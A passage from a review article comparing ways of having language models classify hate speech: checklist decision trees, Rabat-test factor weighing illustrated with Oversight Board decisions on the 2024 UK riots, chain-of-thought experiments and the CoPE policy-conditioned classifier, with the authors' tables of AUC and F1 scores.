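- **Target.** The model tests claims such as "This text is about Muslims". If it accepts none of them, a verdict of hate becomes non-hate.
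- **Counter-speech.** A program replaces any quotation with "[X]". The text counts as hate only if the quotation is hateful and the surrounding words support it.
- **Reclaimed slurs.** If the model accepts "This text is about myself", a verdict of hate becomes non-hate.
- **Dehumanising comparisons.** If the text is about a protected group, has a negative tone and mentions something like rats, insects or a plague, a verdict of non-hate becomes hate.

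Together the rules raised accuracy on HateCheck to 87.3%. That figure overstates their benefit, since the rules came from a study of errors on HateCheck itself. ETHOS, a set of 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit, was a fairer test, and accuracy there rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. The target rule alone added 9.1 points on ETHOS. But with that rule, the model missed more hate speech on HateCheck when the writer had disguised a group's name with odd spellings.

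The counter-speech rule shows how closely a handwritten rule can fit the data it was based on. It raised accuracy from 0 to 100% on HateCheck's denunciations that quote hate speech, but changed nothing on ETHOS. It also ignored hate outside the quotation marks. When Goldzycher and Schneider extended it to cover the text outside the quotes, the extended rule lost the entire gain on HateCheck, probably because the model misclassified angry denunciations as hate.

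### Ten questions

Girón and colleagues published the fullest version of this position, xList-Hate, in February 2026. They compared ten definitions of hate speech, five from organisations and five from platforms, and derived ten questions from them.

| | The question asks whether the text | Where the component appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | targets someone because of a protected characteristic | All ten definitions |
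| 2 | is derogatory because of that characteristic | Hostile content of some kind in all ten |
| 3 | uses a slur, epithet or negative stereotype | UNESCO and Meta, for stereotypes |
| 4 | dehumanises a group or demonises it as a threat | Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit |
| 5 | blames a group for society's problems | UNESCO |
| 6 | calls for excluding a group or denying it rights | Council of Europe, TikTok |
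| 7 | threatens a group or wishes it harm | A milder form of question 8 |
| 8 | calls on others to attack a group | United Nations, Council of Europe, UNESCO |
| 9 | seriously endorses the hateful message | Added to protect quotation, reporting and jokes |
| 10 | would make a member of the group reasonably feel attacked | Added from moderation practice |

Each question comes with a note on its scope and several worked examples. If the model refuses to answer or ignores the required format, a program adds the opening of the answer line and checks whether "Yes" or "No" is the more likely next word. A refusal therefore doesn't automatically count as a "no", whereas it did in Korre and colleagues' experiment.

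One of the worked examples is "I hate Muslims. They are disgusting and backward". Its row of answers would be 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means yes. The example vilifies a religious group and the speaker means it, but it contains no slur, scapegoating, call for exclusion, threat or incitement.

### One comment through the tree

An algorithm builds the decision tree by finding the question whose answer best separates hateful from non-hateful texts, splitting the texts on that question, and repeating the search within each branch. Every endpoint, or *leaf*, must contain at least 1% of the training texts. The majority label at a leaf becomes the verdict for any text that reaches it.

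Girón and colleagues print a tree that they trained on the Measuring Hate Speech labels, using answers from Mistral 24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters. One comment says that its writer had learned "that women ain't shit". It takes this route:

1. *Question 3, slur or stereotype:* yes. The model treats the phrase as an epithet.
2. *Question 9, endorsement:* yes. The writer is expressing a belief, not quoting one.
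3. *Question 7, threat:* no.
4. *Question 4, dehumanisation:* yes.
5. *Question 5, blame:* no. The comment calls women worthless but doesn't blame them for any social problem.
6. *Leaf:* hate, with a score of 0.60, meaning that 60% of the training comments at this leaf carried the hate label.

The dataset also labels this comment as hate. A reader can follow each step and object to it. For instance, a worked example in the prompts treats calling men "trash" as an insult and not a slur, which suggests that the first answer here should have been "no". But the tree does not flag such errors. Paschalides and colleagues point out that fixed rules and learned trees both show which answers decided a verdict, but that finding the wrong answers requires human labels for the components.

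Other learned rules keep more information than a yes or no. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, replaced the questions with a list of adjectives that social scientists had drawn up. For each adjective, they measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked if the word described the text. A small neural network then learned which adjectives mattered for each label. Its average macro-F1 was 0.69 over five datasets, not all of them about hate speech, and it beat the most recent published results on four. Its weakness for this purpose is that the adjectives don't correspond to the components of a legal or platform definition. Measuring Hate Speech combines answers to survey items differently, using Rasch measurement, a statistical method that places them on a single scale.

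### Compared with a direct verdict

Girón and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on where a moderator sets the threshold for removal, so it doesn't measure how many lawful posts a system would flag in use.

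They compared the checklist with a prompt that asked for a direct yes or no and contained no examples. They used eight open models and five datasets, including Stormfront, a set of posts from a white supremacist forum. For each dataset, they averaged the results of trees trained on other datasets, so no tree had seen labels from the dataset it was tested on. Each cell gives the AUC of the direct verdict, then of the checklist:

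| Model | ETHOS | HateCheck | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.713 / 0.724 | 0.718 / 0.743 | 0.534 / 0.519 | 0.599 / 0.634 | 0.726 / 0.708 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.804 / 0.883 | 0.783 / 0.898 | 0.621 / 0.767 | 0.691 / 0.815 | 0.765 / 0.850 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.819 / 0.882 | 0.812 / 0.880 | 0.619 / 0.806 | 0.671 / 0.819 | 0.797 / 0.860 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 / 0.908 | 0.835 / 0.935 | 0.621 / 0.797 | 0.696 / 0.811 | 0.800 / 0.877 |
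| Llama 3 8B | 0.799 / 0.804 | 0.803 / 0.853 | 0.562 / 0.608 | 0.648 / 0.725 | 0.795 / 0.784 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.845 / 0.902 | 0.843 / 0.929 | 0.662 / 0.831 | 0.696 / 0.762 | 0.813 / 0.866 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.834 / 0.912 | 0.877 / 0.956 | 0.625 / 0.802 | 0.686 / 0.796 | 0.815 / 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.832 / 0.902 | 0.868 / 0.925 | 0.605 / 0.802 | 0.679 / 0.779 | 0.806 / 0.877 |

The checklist did better than the direct prompt in 37 of the 40 cells. The gains were largest on HateXplain, where the direct verdicts were not far above chance. This is strong evidence that the whole method ranks texts better than a bare direct prompt, at least for open models of this size.

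It is weaker evidence for asking separate questions, because the checklist's tree had also learned from thousands of human labels, which the direct verdict lacked. Those labels came from other datasets, but the tree could still learn from them which answers people tend to associate with hate speech. The checklist prompts also contained notes and worked examples. Girón and colleagues report no run that combines the ten answers without labels, for instance by counting the yeses, and none that gives the direct prompt comparable examples. Either run would help show how much of the gain came from the questions.

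In their results, changing only the training labels while keeping the answers the same made almost no difference for Mistral 7B on ETHOS. The AUC was 0.908, 0.908 and 0.907 for trees trained on Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Stormfront, which suggests that the answers themselves carried most of the information. The labels mattered more for Llama 3 8B on HateCheck. Its AUC was 0.908 with labels from Measuring Hate Speech and 0.909 with labels from Stormfront, both better than its direct verdict (0.803), but only 0.742 with labels from HateXplain.

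Question 9 further complicates the comparison because answering it comes close to giving a direct verdict. The question is whether the speaker endorses "the hateful message" and, in its note, whether the text is "actually advocating hate". It is also among the five questions that the trees rely on most.

### Compared with fine-tuned classifiers

The other baseline was *fine-tuning*, in which the model itself learns from a dataset's labels. On test data from the same dataset, fine-tuning beat the checklist in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, the checklist scored 0.846 against fine-tuning's 0.913 on Measuring Hate Speech, 0.837 against 0.915 on HateXplain, and 0.900 against 0.950 on Stormfront. With Llama 3 1B, the gap on Measuring Hate Speech was far larger, at 0.642 against 0.894.

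The argument for transfer depends on the results for other datasets. Each cell below gives the average AUC on the four datasets that the system did not train on, first for the checklist and then for fine-tuning:

| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.684 / 0.851 | 0.569 / 0.788 | 0.659 / 0.789 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.853 / 0.864 | 0.858 / 0.830 | 0.843 / 0.827 |
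| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 / 0.886 | 0.854 / 0.884 | 0.857 / 0.861 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.885 / 0.890 | 0.885 / 0.862 | 0.854 / 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.816 / 0.887 | 0.731 / 0.832 | 0.755 / 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.871 / 0.896 | 0.871 / 0.861 | 0.862 / 0.872 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.897 / 0.910 | 0.901 / 0.658 | 0.863 / 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.870 / 0.889 | 0.883 / 0.864 | 0.846 / 0.862 |

Fine-tuning did better in 16 of the 24 pairs, including all eight where the training data was Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and broadest of the three datasets. The checklist's biggest win was with Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain, largely because the fine-tuned model scored only 0.524 on HateCheck, close to guessing. That score could reflect a failed training run rather than a typical result.

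Girón and colleagues nevertheless claim that the checklist is consistently more robust. They base this mainly on *relative AUC*, which is a system's score on another dataset as a percentage of its score on the dataset it was trained on. This measure can be misleading because a low score on the training dataset raises it. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, had an AUC of 0.149 on that dataset, much worse than chance, and between 0.215 and 0.358 on the others. Its average relative AUC was 194%, by far the highest for any system trained on HateXplain.

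The claim has stronger support when the checklist is compared with smaller classifiers like DeBERTa. With any model of at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist had a higher average AUC on unfamiliar datasets than all four small classifiers tested, whichever dataset supplied the labels. A platform that would otherwise use one of these classifiers could expect better transfer from a checklist, but each text would take more computing time. Gemma 3 27B took 2.7 seconds to answer the ten questions for one text on a single graphics card.

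The checklist is also easier to adapt. A platform that changes its policy can relabel a sample of texts and fit a new tree to the model's stored answers to the checklist questions. Training the tree takes almost no time, whereas fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on Measuring Hate Speech took more than 35 hours.

### Labelling habits and legal requirements

A learned rule relies on whatever best predicts the labels, which may not be what the definition requires. In Girón and colleagues' trees, the questions on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement had the most influence. The question about a protected target had little influence with any dataset or model they used. Yet they describe a protected target as a necessary condition of hate speech, and EU and German law both require one. Von Cossel's Rulemap joins the protected target to the other elements with AND, so it remains a requirement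 regardless of patterns in the data.

Girón and colleagues reply that question 1 is largely redundant once the tree has the answer about threats, because texts that dehumanise or threaten a group nearly always have a target. This is probably true of the comments in their datasets, but questions 4 to 8 refer only to "some group", which need not be a protected one.

The printed tree can misclassify incitement because one of its paths never tests whether the target group is protected or whether the text incites violence. A text follows this path if the model finds a threat and endorsement but no slur, blame or dehumanisation, and the path ends at non-hate with a score of 0.52. One worked example in the prompts is a call to kill "every last one of those traitors" who voted for a policy. If the model gave those five answers, the tree would return non-hate, which is the right result under Article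 1(1)(a) of the EU Framework Decision because the article doesn't cover political groups. But a call to kill the members of a religious group that received the same five answers would also be classified as non-hate, although incitement to violence against a religious group is a central case under the article.

The target question also seems worth keeping, since it produced most of Goldzycher and Schneider's improvement on ETHOS. Their first claim was only about hate speech in general, so the target rule added information the model had not been using.

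Girón and colleagues argue that the checklist resists annotators' mistakes. The model answers the questions without seeing any labels, and two texts with the same ten answers must receive the same verdict, so the tree cannot memorise a single mislabelled comment. Their example is a comment that contains a racial slur and calls its targets dirty. It follows the same path as the comment about women and is also classified as hate. The dataset labels it non-hate, which they call a clear annotation error. They may be right, but the slur is a variant that some Black speakers use among themselves, and the annotators may have read it that way. The leaf's verdict is also far from certain, since 40% of the training comments that reached it were not labelled hate.

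The argument works for scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out within a leaf, but not for consistent errors. If annotators regularly excuse misogyny, for example, the majority label at a leaf will reflect that, and more data from the same annotators will only reinforce it.

The rule also depends on the model that answers the questions. Trees built on larger models' answers gave much more weight to slurs, and Girón and colleagues suggest that larger models recognise more of them. This dependence can help because the tree can learn to ignore a question that a model answers badly. But when a platform changes models, the same policy and labels can produce a different rule, which a public authority would find hard to justify.

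A learned rule is therefore better suited to platform policies, where many components are factors and nobody has written down their weights. For a criminal offence, a designer could make the required elements fixed conditions and learn only the rest from data, or train the tree on labels from lawyers. Such labels are scarce. Zufall and colleagues' dataset of 1,006 posts has only 40 punishable ones. If every leaf must hold at least 1% of the posts, at most three leaves could consist entirely of punishable posts.

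## The case for writing out each factor and letting the model weigh them

Under some legal standards, a court considers the speaker's influence, the size of the audience and the tension in the country, then judges how serious the speech is as a whole. A strong factor can make up for a weak one, so a rule like von Cossel's, which clears a post as soon as one required branch is false, fits such a standard badly. A learned rule can handle trade-offs, but it needs many labelled cases. Alternatively, the model can weigh the factors itself, discussing each one in writing before giving a verdict in the same response.

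The argument for this method comes mainly from law. A court that applies a multi-factor standard explains how it assessed each factor and why together they justify the result. A model that writes the same kind of analysis can consider how the factors interact and note when a fact is missing. The experimental evidence is much thinner, because most of the experiments used steps unrelated to any definition or tested offences that consist largely of required elements.

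### The six parts of the Rabat test

The Rabat Plan of Action advises states on how to apply Article 20(2) of the Covenant. Experts adopted it in the Moroccan capital on 5 October 2012, after regional workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. The official text is an appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN's human rights office. The Plan sets a high threshold for restricting speech, because restrictions must remain the exception, and proposes a six-part test for criminal offences:

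| Part | What a court considers | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation when the speaker made and spread the statement | "Of great importance" |
| Speaker | Position or status, particularly in the eyes of the audience | "Should be considered" |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite | Required; negligence and recklessness are not enough |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the speech was, its style and its arguments | Things the analysis "may include" |
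| Extent | Reach, frequency, means of distribution, and whether the audience could act on the incitement | A list of things to consider |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the speech had a reasonable probability of causing action against the group | Some risk of harm is required, though the harm need not occur |

UN documents differ on whether a statement must satisfy all six parts of the test. According to the *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"*, the Plan suggests that a statement must fulfil each part to be a criminal offence. The paragraph of the Plan that sets out the test does not say this. It presents intent and risk of harm as requirements, but for the other four parts it describes what courts should look at without setting a minimum.

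Every statement has a context and a speaker, so it is also unclear what "fulfilling" either would mean. To turn context into an element, someone would have to write a proposition such as "the situation was tense enough for this speech to lead to violence". Deciding whether that is true already requires most of the weighing the rule was supposed to replace.

The most natural reading is that intent and likelihood are required elements, and that the other four parts are largely evidence about them. The Plan notes that context can bear directly on intent and causation, and a speaker's influence and the size of the audience affect likelihood. A prompt that followed the Plan would therefore have the model weigh those four parts as evidence, but a huge audience could not make up for a lack of intent.

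The factors can also be used to grade the severity of speech rather than to convict anyone. *Hate speech severity assessment*, guidance from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), adapts the Rabat test for a preliminary assessment of a case's severity. Grading severity doesn't require any particular factor to be met.

### Weighing without a formula

In principle, an AND/OR rule can capture a weighing standard, contrary to the claim that none can. If a model answers yes or no on six factors, there are only 64 possible sets of answers, and a lawyer could assign a verdict to each. With three grades per factor, there are 729 sets, which would be tedious but still possible to work through.

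Reducing each factor to a yes or a grade discards much of the detail needed to weigh it against the others. A preacher whose congregation lives next door to the targeted group and a television host with a scattered national audience may both count as influential speakers. The preacher's influence matters more if the speech calls for an attack tonight, while the host's may matter more if it calls for years of discrimination. A points system loses the same detail. It also gives each factor a constant weight, although a large audience adds little to the risk of violence if nobody in it can act.

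Learning the rule from decided cases isn't practical either. OHCHR describes the case law on incitement to hatred as scarce and ad hoc, and national laws as varied, with some too narrow and others too vague. A decision tree trained on verdicts from several countries would learn a mixture of their laws, and no single country is likely to have enough cases to train one.

The drawback of letting the model weigh the factors is that nobody sets the weights. A reviewer can read that the model rated the audience as small, but can't look up how much this counted. The written discussion may not be what produced the verdict, and the verdict may contradict one of the model's findings, for instance that intent is absent.

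A program could prevent that last error. The model would finish its discussion with separate yes/no rulings on intent and likelihood, and the program would reject a verdict of incitement unless both were yes. The model would still weigh the other four factors. This uses a fixed rule, as the statutory approach does, but only for the part of the test that has one.

### A worked example from the 2024 UK riots

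Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, uses the Rabat factors even though it is not a criminal court. Its *Knin cartoon decision* concerned a Facebook post that compared ethnic Serbs to rats and celebrated past discrimination against them. Meta kept the post up despite more than 390 user reports and called this an error only when it had to explain itself to the Board. The Board considered the Rabat factors and found removal necessary. It said it would have reached a similar conclusion about any content that targeted an ethnic group in this way, especially in a region with a recent history of ethnic conflict. The Board therefore gave the content the most weight and treated the context as strengthening the case for removal.

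The Oversight Board's later decision in *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) gives enough facts to work through all six factors. In July 2024 an attacker killed three girls in Southport, England, and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots against Muslims and immigrants followed. The Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three Facebook posts from that period. One, a text posted two days after the killings, called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" lived. The table arranges the Board's facts under the Rabat headings as an illustration, not as the Board's own analysis.

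| Factor | Facts about the text post | Does the post itself reveal them? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The day before, a group attacked a mosque with bricks and petrol bombs | In part; it refers to the riots |
| Speaker | A Facebook user who did not respond to the Board's request for a statement | No |
| Intent | The post argues that violence is necessary to make the authorities listen | Largely |
| Content and form | A direct call for arson and attacks on mosques | Yes |
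| Extent | More than 1,000 views and fewer than 50 comments | No |
| Likelihood | Similar violence was spreading across the country | No |

A model with these facts could reasonably conclude that the post is incitement. The reach was modest and the speaker's standing is unknown, but the post called for the kind of attack already taking place. A rule that required a positive answer on all six factors would clear the post for lack of information about the speaker. The Board applied Meta's policy on violence and incitement and found a risk of likely and imminent harm.

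The second post is a harder case because none of its words call for violence. It showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the caption "Here we go again" and a time and place to gather in Newcastle. Meta said the post had neither a threat nor a clear target, and that it would need one or the other to break the rules, even during widespread disorder. The Oversight Board replied that this reading strained credibility. People had by then attacked a hotel that housed asylum seekers and set fire to a library, and in that setting the image was a clear call to continue.

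The Board said Meta's failure to recognise either image as a violation suggested that its guidance to reviewers was too formulaic. This favours a full discussion over a checklist, since a question about explicit threats would probably get a "no" for the Newcastle post. But the Board still required a threat, and it found that the image, the caption and the riots together amounted to one. A prompt writer could ask for the same judgement in a component question by adding a note to read the post in light of recent events.

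### Facts that a bare post leaves out

Most hate speech datasets give the model only the text of a message. Berezin and colleagues list what this omits: who is speaking and to whom, when and where, their earlier interactions, which norms apply, and how the audience received the message. The same slur can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity within the group, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderation decision.

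A post on its own normally settles only the content and form factor of the Rabat test. It may give good evidence of intent, as the call for arson does, but it seldom reveals the speaker's status and cannot show how many people later saw it. The likelihood of harm depends on all of these and on events outside the platform. HateCheck's sentences are invented, so they have no speaker, no audience and no correct Rabat verdict. Even a perfect score on HateCheck therefore wouldn't show that a model can apply the test.

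A model that must rule on every factor, even those it lacks information about, has to guess from the wording. It then counts violent language three times, as content, as evidence of intent, and as a sign that violence is likely. The response appears to contain six findings but rests on one piece of evidence. The method is weakest here because a long analysis may persuade a reader that the model had more information than it did.

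A better response would separate what the post shows from what it doesn't. For the text post from the riots, without any further information, it might run like this:

- **Content and form:** a direct call to burn buildings where migrants live.
- **Intent:** the writer defends the violence as necessary, and nothing suggests quotation or irony.
- **Context:** the post mentions riots, but its date and place are unknown.
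- **Speaker and extent:** unknown.
- **Likelihood:** cannot be determined without the date, the place and the reach.
- **Conclusion:** incitement if riots were under way where the post circulated; otherwise undecided. A reviewer should check the date and location first.

Many tasks don't allow "undecided" as an answer, so designers have to choose a default. The German scheme for insult and defamation leaves opinions undecided when the considerations conflict, and it leaves factual claims undecided because a court would have to take evidence on whether they are true. Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided posts as not punishable, but they point out that the opposite default would be defensible for a system that only selects posts for human review.

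The Rabat Plan distinguishes speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and speech that is lawful but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. These categories are useful even when a model can't establish the likelihood of harm. It then has no basis for calling a post criminal, but it can often tell that the post deserves attention.

Some of the missing facts are easy to supply. A platform knows when a user posted something, how many people saw it and how many follow the account, and it can add these to the prompt. Describing the local situation is harder. Meta designated the UK a high-risk location on 6 August 2024, after all three posts were online. Its automated systems had found no violation in any of them, both on first review and on appeal. The Oversight Board recommended that in-house staff give reviewers temporary, context-specific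 guidance during a crisis. Such guidance could also go into a model's prompt, though it would help only if staff wrote it in time.

Even a good briefing may not be enough. UNHCR stresses that whoever assesses severity needs a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics. The High Commissioner's introduction to the Rabat Plan goes further, arguing that because local conditions and history matter, an independent judiciary is vital for deciding incitement cases. This is a good reason not to let a model make the final decision on a prosecution, but a model could still prepare a file for a judge.

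Adding context also doesn't settle which facts should count. Berezin and colleagues define toxicity by its effect on an audience. In their example, a hostile message in Chinese is low in toxicity for someone who can't read Chinese, because it causes no stress. A joke that the speaker thought harmless can be toxic if it distresses the listener. The Rabat test requires intent, so the joke could not be criminal incitement, however much distress it caused. A prompt therefore has to state the standard as well as the facts, or the model may judge the facts by the wrong standard.

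### Experiments with reasoning before the verdict

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An experiment with this method is a direct test of factor-by-factor prompting only if the reasoning follows the components of a definition of hate speech. If the model reasons freely or follows other steps, the experiment can show whether writing before the verdict changes accuracy, but not whether discussing the right factors helps.

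*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) compared a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on HateCheck. The paper comes from a Japanese language-processing conference and was not peer reviewed. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to check for profanity or offensive language first and then decide whether the text was hateful, reasoning in two or three short sentences. These steps are not the components of a definition of hate speech, and neither prompt contained a definition.

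Ye and colleagues divided the sentences into four groups, according to whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. They then changed the swear words and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, they might remove the swear word from a harmless complaint about a late train, or add one to a hateful sentence that had none. Models often flagged harmless sentences only because they contained profanity. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy on the unaltered versions of these harmless, profane sentences. When Ye and colleagues added swear words to harmless sentences, reasoning helped the larger models but often made the smaller ones worse. Asking about profanity first may have drawn attention to the cue that misleads the models.

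Ye and colleagues also tested a second dataset, REACT, which has separate labels for hate and profanity and covers several languages and target groups. Each cell gives accuracy with the direct prompt, then with chain of thought, when the prompt contained no examples:

| Model | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
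| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.89 |

Reasoning made the two 8-billion-parameter models flag more posts, so they caught more hate speech and raised more false alarms. It had the opposite effect on the two larger models. With reasoning, Gemma 3 12B missed almost half of the hateful posts that contained no profanity, up from under a quarter. Averaged over the four groups, only Llama 3.1 did better with reasoning. When the prompt included examples, reasoning lowered accuracy on both kinds of hateful post for all four models.

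This is decent evidence that a few sentences of reasoning don't reliably improve verdicts from small open models. We can learn little from it about whether discussing a definition's factors helps, because the prompt directed the models to focus on profanity instead.

Von Cossel's long-context prompt, by contrast, did follow the elements of a definition. F1, calculated from the published precision and recall, was 0.02 to 0.09 higher with this prompt than with the zero-context direct verdict for four of the six models, and slightly lower for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. The longer prompt also supplied the statute and definitions, so the gains may not come from the written analysis. Some of the models, such as OpenAI's o1, generate hidden reasoning before any answer, so even their direct verdicts followed some reasoning. The experiment also didn't test weighing, because the elements of section 130(1)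 are requirements.

Gnadt and colleagues come closest to a test of the position, because the last three of their six decisions concern the balance between free expression and the victim's honour. A statement on a topic of public interest, for instance, enjoys a presumption in favour of free speech. Besides the titles-only prompt and the single prompt with all six decisions, they tested one that described the offences. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over prompts with and without worked examples:

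| Model | Titles only | Description | Six decisions, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.529 | 0.588 | 0.598 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| Average | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since both prompts explain what the offences consist of. Setting out the decisions helped Gemma-4 26B and Qwen3.5 9B a little, hurt Gemma-4 E4B by more than it helped either of them, and made almost no difference to EuroLLM. The strongest model gained the most, which fits the idea that weighing several factors takes a capable model, but four models are too few to show a trend.

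Given eight worked examples, chosen by a search for the best-performing set, Gemma-4 26B scored 0.754 with the six decisions and 0.723 with titles only. The 0.754 was the highest score of any prompt in the study. The gap of 0.03 is about the same without those examples, so the gains from the examples and from the six decisions seem to add up.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. Gnadt and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and they describe reasoning-based legal prompting as an underexplored extension. Their main text is also unclear about whether the models wrote an answer to each of the six decisions or only read them and returned true or false. If the models only returned a label, the experiment tested a more detailed direct prompt rather than a written discussion.

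Older work gave similarly mixed results. In *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023) asked three models for a label and for the group that the post targeted, which is one of several components in most definitions of hate speech. On HateXplain, macro-F1 rose from 0.39 to about 0.50 for GPT-3.5, but fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for text-davinci-003 and from 0.59 to 0.52 for Flan-T5. Asking instead for the offending words, which is free explanation rather than a judgement on a component, also helped GPT-3.5 and hurt the other two. The prompts asked for the label first, so the models may have written it before the target or the words, which then could not have influenced it.

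Roy and colleagues also tried giving the model the correct target in the prompt. In one of their datasets, they entered the target of every non-hateful post as "none", which revealed the correct label. A test of the Rabat factors could have the same problem if the researchers wrote background notes only for the posts they already considered dangerous.

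## The case for one direct verdict

In most of the studies above, the direct verdict is the baseline for testing a more elaborate method. Few researchers defend it as a method in its own right. The best argument for it is that hatefulness is a property of the whole utterance, so a model can give a defensible answer about one component and still reach the wrong verdict. Asking for a single answer also leaves only one chance for error and takes little compute. The main objection is that a label alone doesn't show whether the model applied the prompt's definition of hate speech or a different one.

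### Counter-speech and irony

One of HateCheck's counter-speech sentences, which Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, give as an example, is "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" A human reader sees at once that the writer is defending gay people. Separate questions about target and abuse can still lead to a verdict of hate, because the sentence concerns two parties:

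| Question | Gay people | The person addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a protected target? | Yes, the group is protected | No |
| Is there abuse? | Only in the quoted words | Yes, the writer calls this person a bigot |

If the model applies the first question to gay people and the second to the person addressed, it answers "yes" twice. Each answer is defensible, but a rule that joins them with AND returns "hate" even though they are about different people.

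Paschalides and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their rule for HateCheck requires both answers to concern the same target, and in notes to the model they explain that mentioning a group isn't targeting it and that rejecting abuse isn't abuse. But a "yes" doesn't identify the target, so a program can't check that the two answers concern the same one. The notes also help only if the model can already identify whom the writer is condemning. A supporter of the direct verdict would say that a model that can do this can already classify the text, so the separate questions add nothing.

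Irony can cause the opposite error, as in this invented post: "Lovely, another refugee family. Just what our street was missing." None of its words is abusive, so a model that answers the abuse question narrowly will output "no". The hostility comes from the combination of the two sentences, since the first would be sincere if the second were "They brought us cake".

This argument is good against crude component questions but weaker against careful ones, such as Girón and colleagues' question about whether the speaker endorses the message. A single question also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the whole sentence. When Melis and colleagues asked three open models for direct verdicts on HateCheck, counter-speech was the hardest category for them. Llama 3 8B, the best of the three, got 93.75% of these cases wrong, apparently because it reacted to particular words or sentence structures.

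Those were small models, none newer than 2024. In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.976 on the whole of HateCheck with a direct verdict, so it made few errors of any kind. A model that reads whole sentences that well should also answer the component questions more accurately, so its score doesn't show that the direct verdict is the better method.

### One answer, one chance of error

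In the earlier three-element example, component answers that were each 90% accurate caught only 73% of the qualifying posts. Each answer would have to be 96.5% accurate to match a direct verdict that catches 90%.

Yes/no answers also discard uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a post targeting a protected group and a 60% probability to it being abusive. It answers "yes" to both questions, and the rule returns "hate". If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%, so "non-hate" is the better verdict. A model that gives a single verdict can take both uncertainties into account.

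The argument is weaker than it looks. A model that gives a direct verdict still has to identify the target and the conduct correctly. It doesn't write down these intermediate answers, so "one chance of error" counts only the visible chances. A narrow question may also be easier to answer than the overall one, and a rule that used probabilities, as von Cossel suggests, would preserve the uncertainty in each answer.

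The cost saving is easier to demonstrate. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, point out that platforms earn very little per post and have to check every one, while users expect posts to appear instantly. Ten separate calls per post are a heavy burden at that scale. The saving nearly disappears if the model returns all its component answers in one response. Paschalides and colleagues paid $0.12 per thousand HateCheck sentences for direct verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 7% more for component answers.

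### CoPE and the written policy

A traditional moderation classifier learns a fixed set of categories, so a platform that changes its policy has to relabel data and retrain the classifier. A *policy-conditioned* classifier instead receives the written policy along with each post, so a moderator can change the rule by editing the policy text.

General-purpose models can also take a policy as a prompt, but Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in wording made the verdicts inconsistent. They therefore trained a model, CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), specifically to follow policies. The company Zentropi developed it with researchers at Stanford by fine-tuning Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. CoPE reads a policy and a post and outputs only a single token, 0 or 1.

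The training method is called *contradictory example training*. Each training item has a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears under several policies with different labels. For instance, "Women can't drive" would break a policy against demeaning generalisations but not one that bans only threats of violence. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would give the same answer under both policies and get one wrong, so the model has to use the policy to get both right.

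This only works if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. Chakrabarti and colleagues refined their policies by a procedure they call *binocular labeling*:

1. A person drafts a policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels a set of posts under both versions.
4. People review only the posts that received different labels, correct those labels, and clarify the policy.
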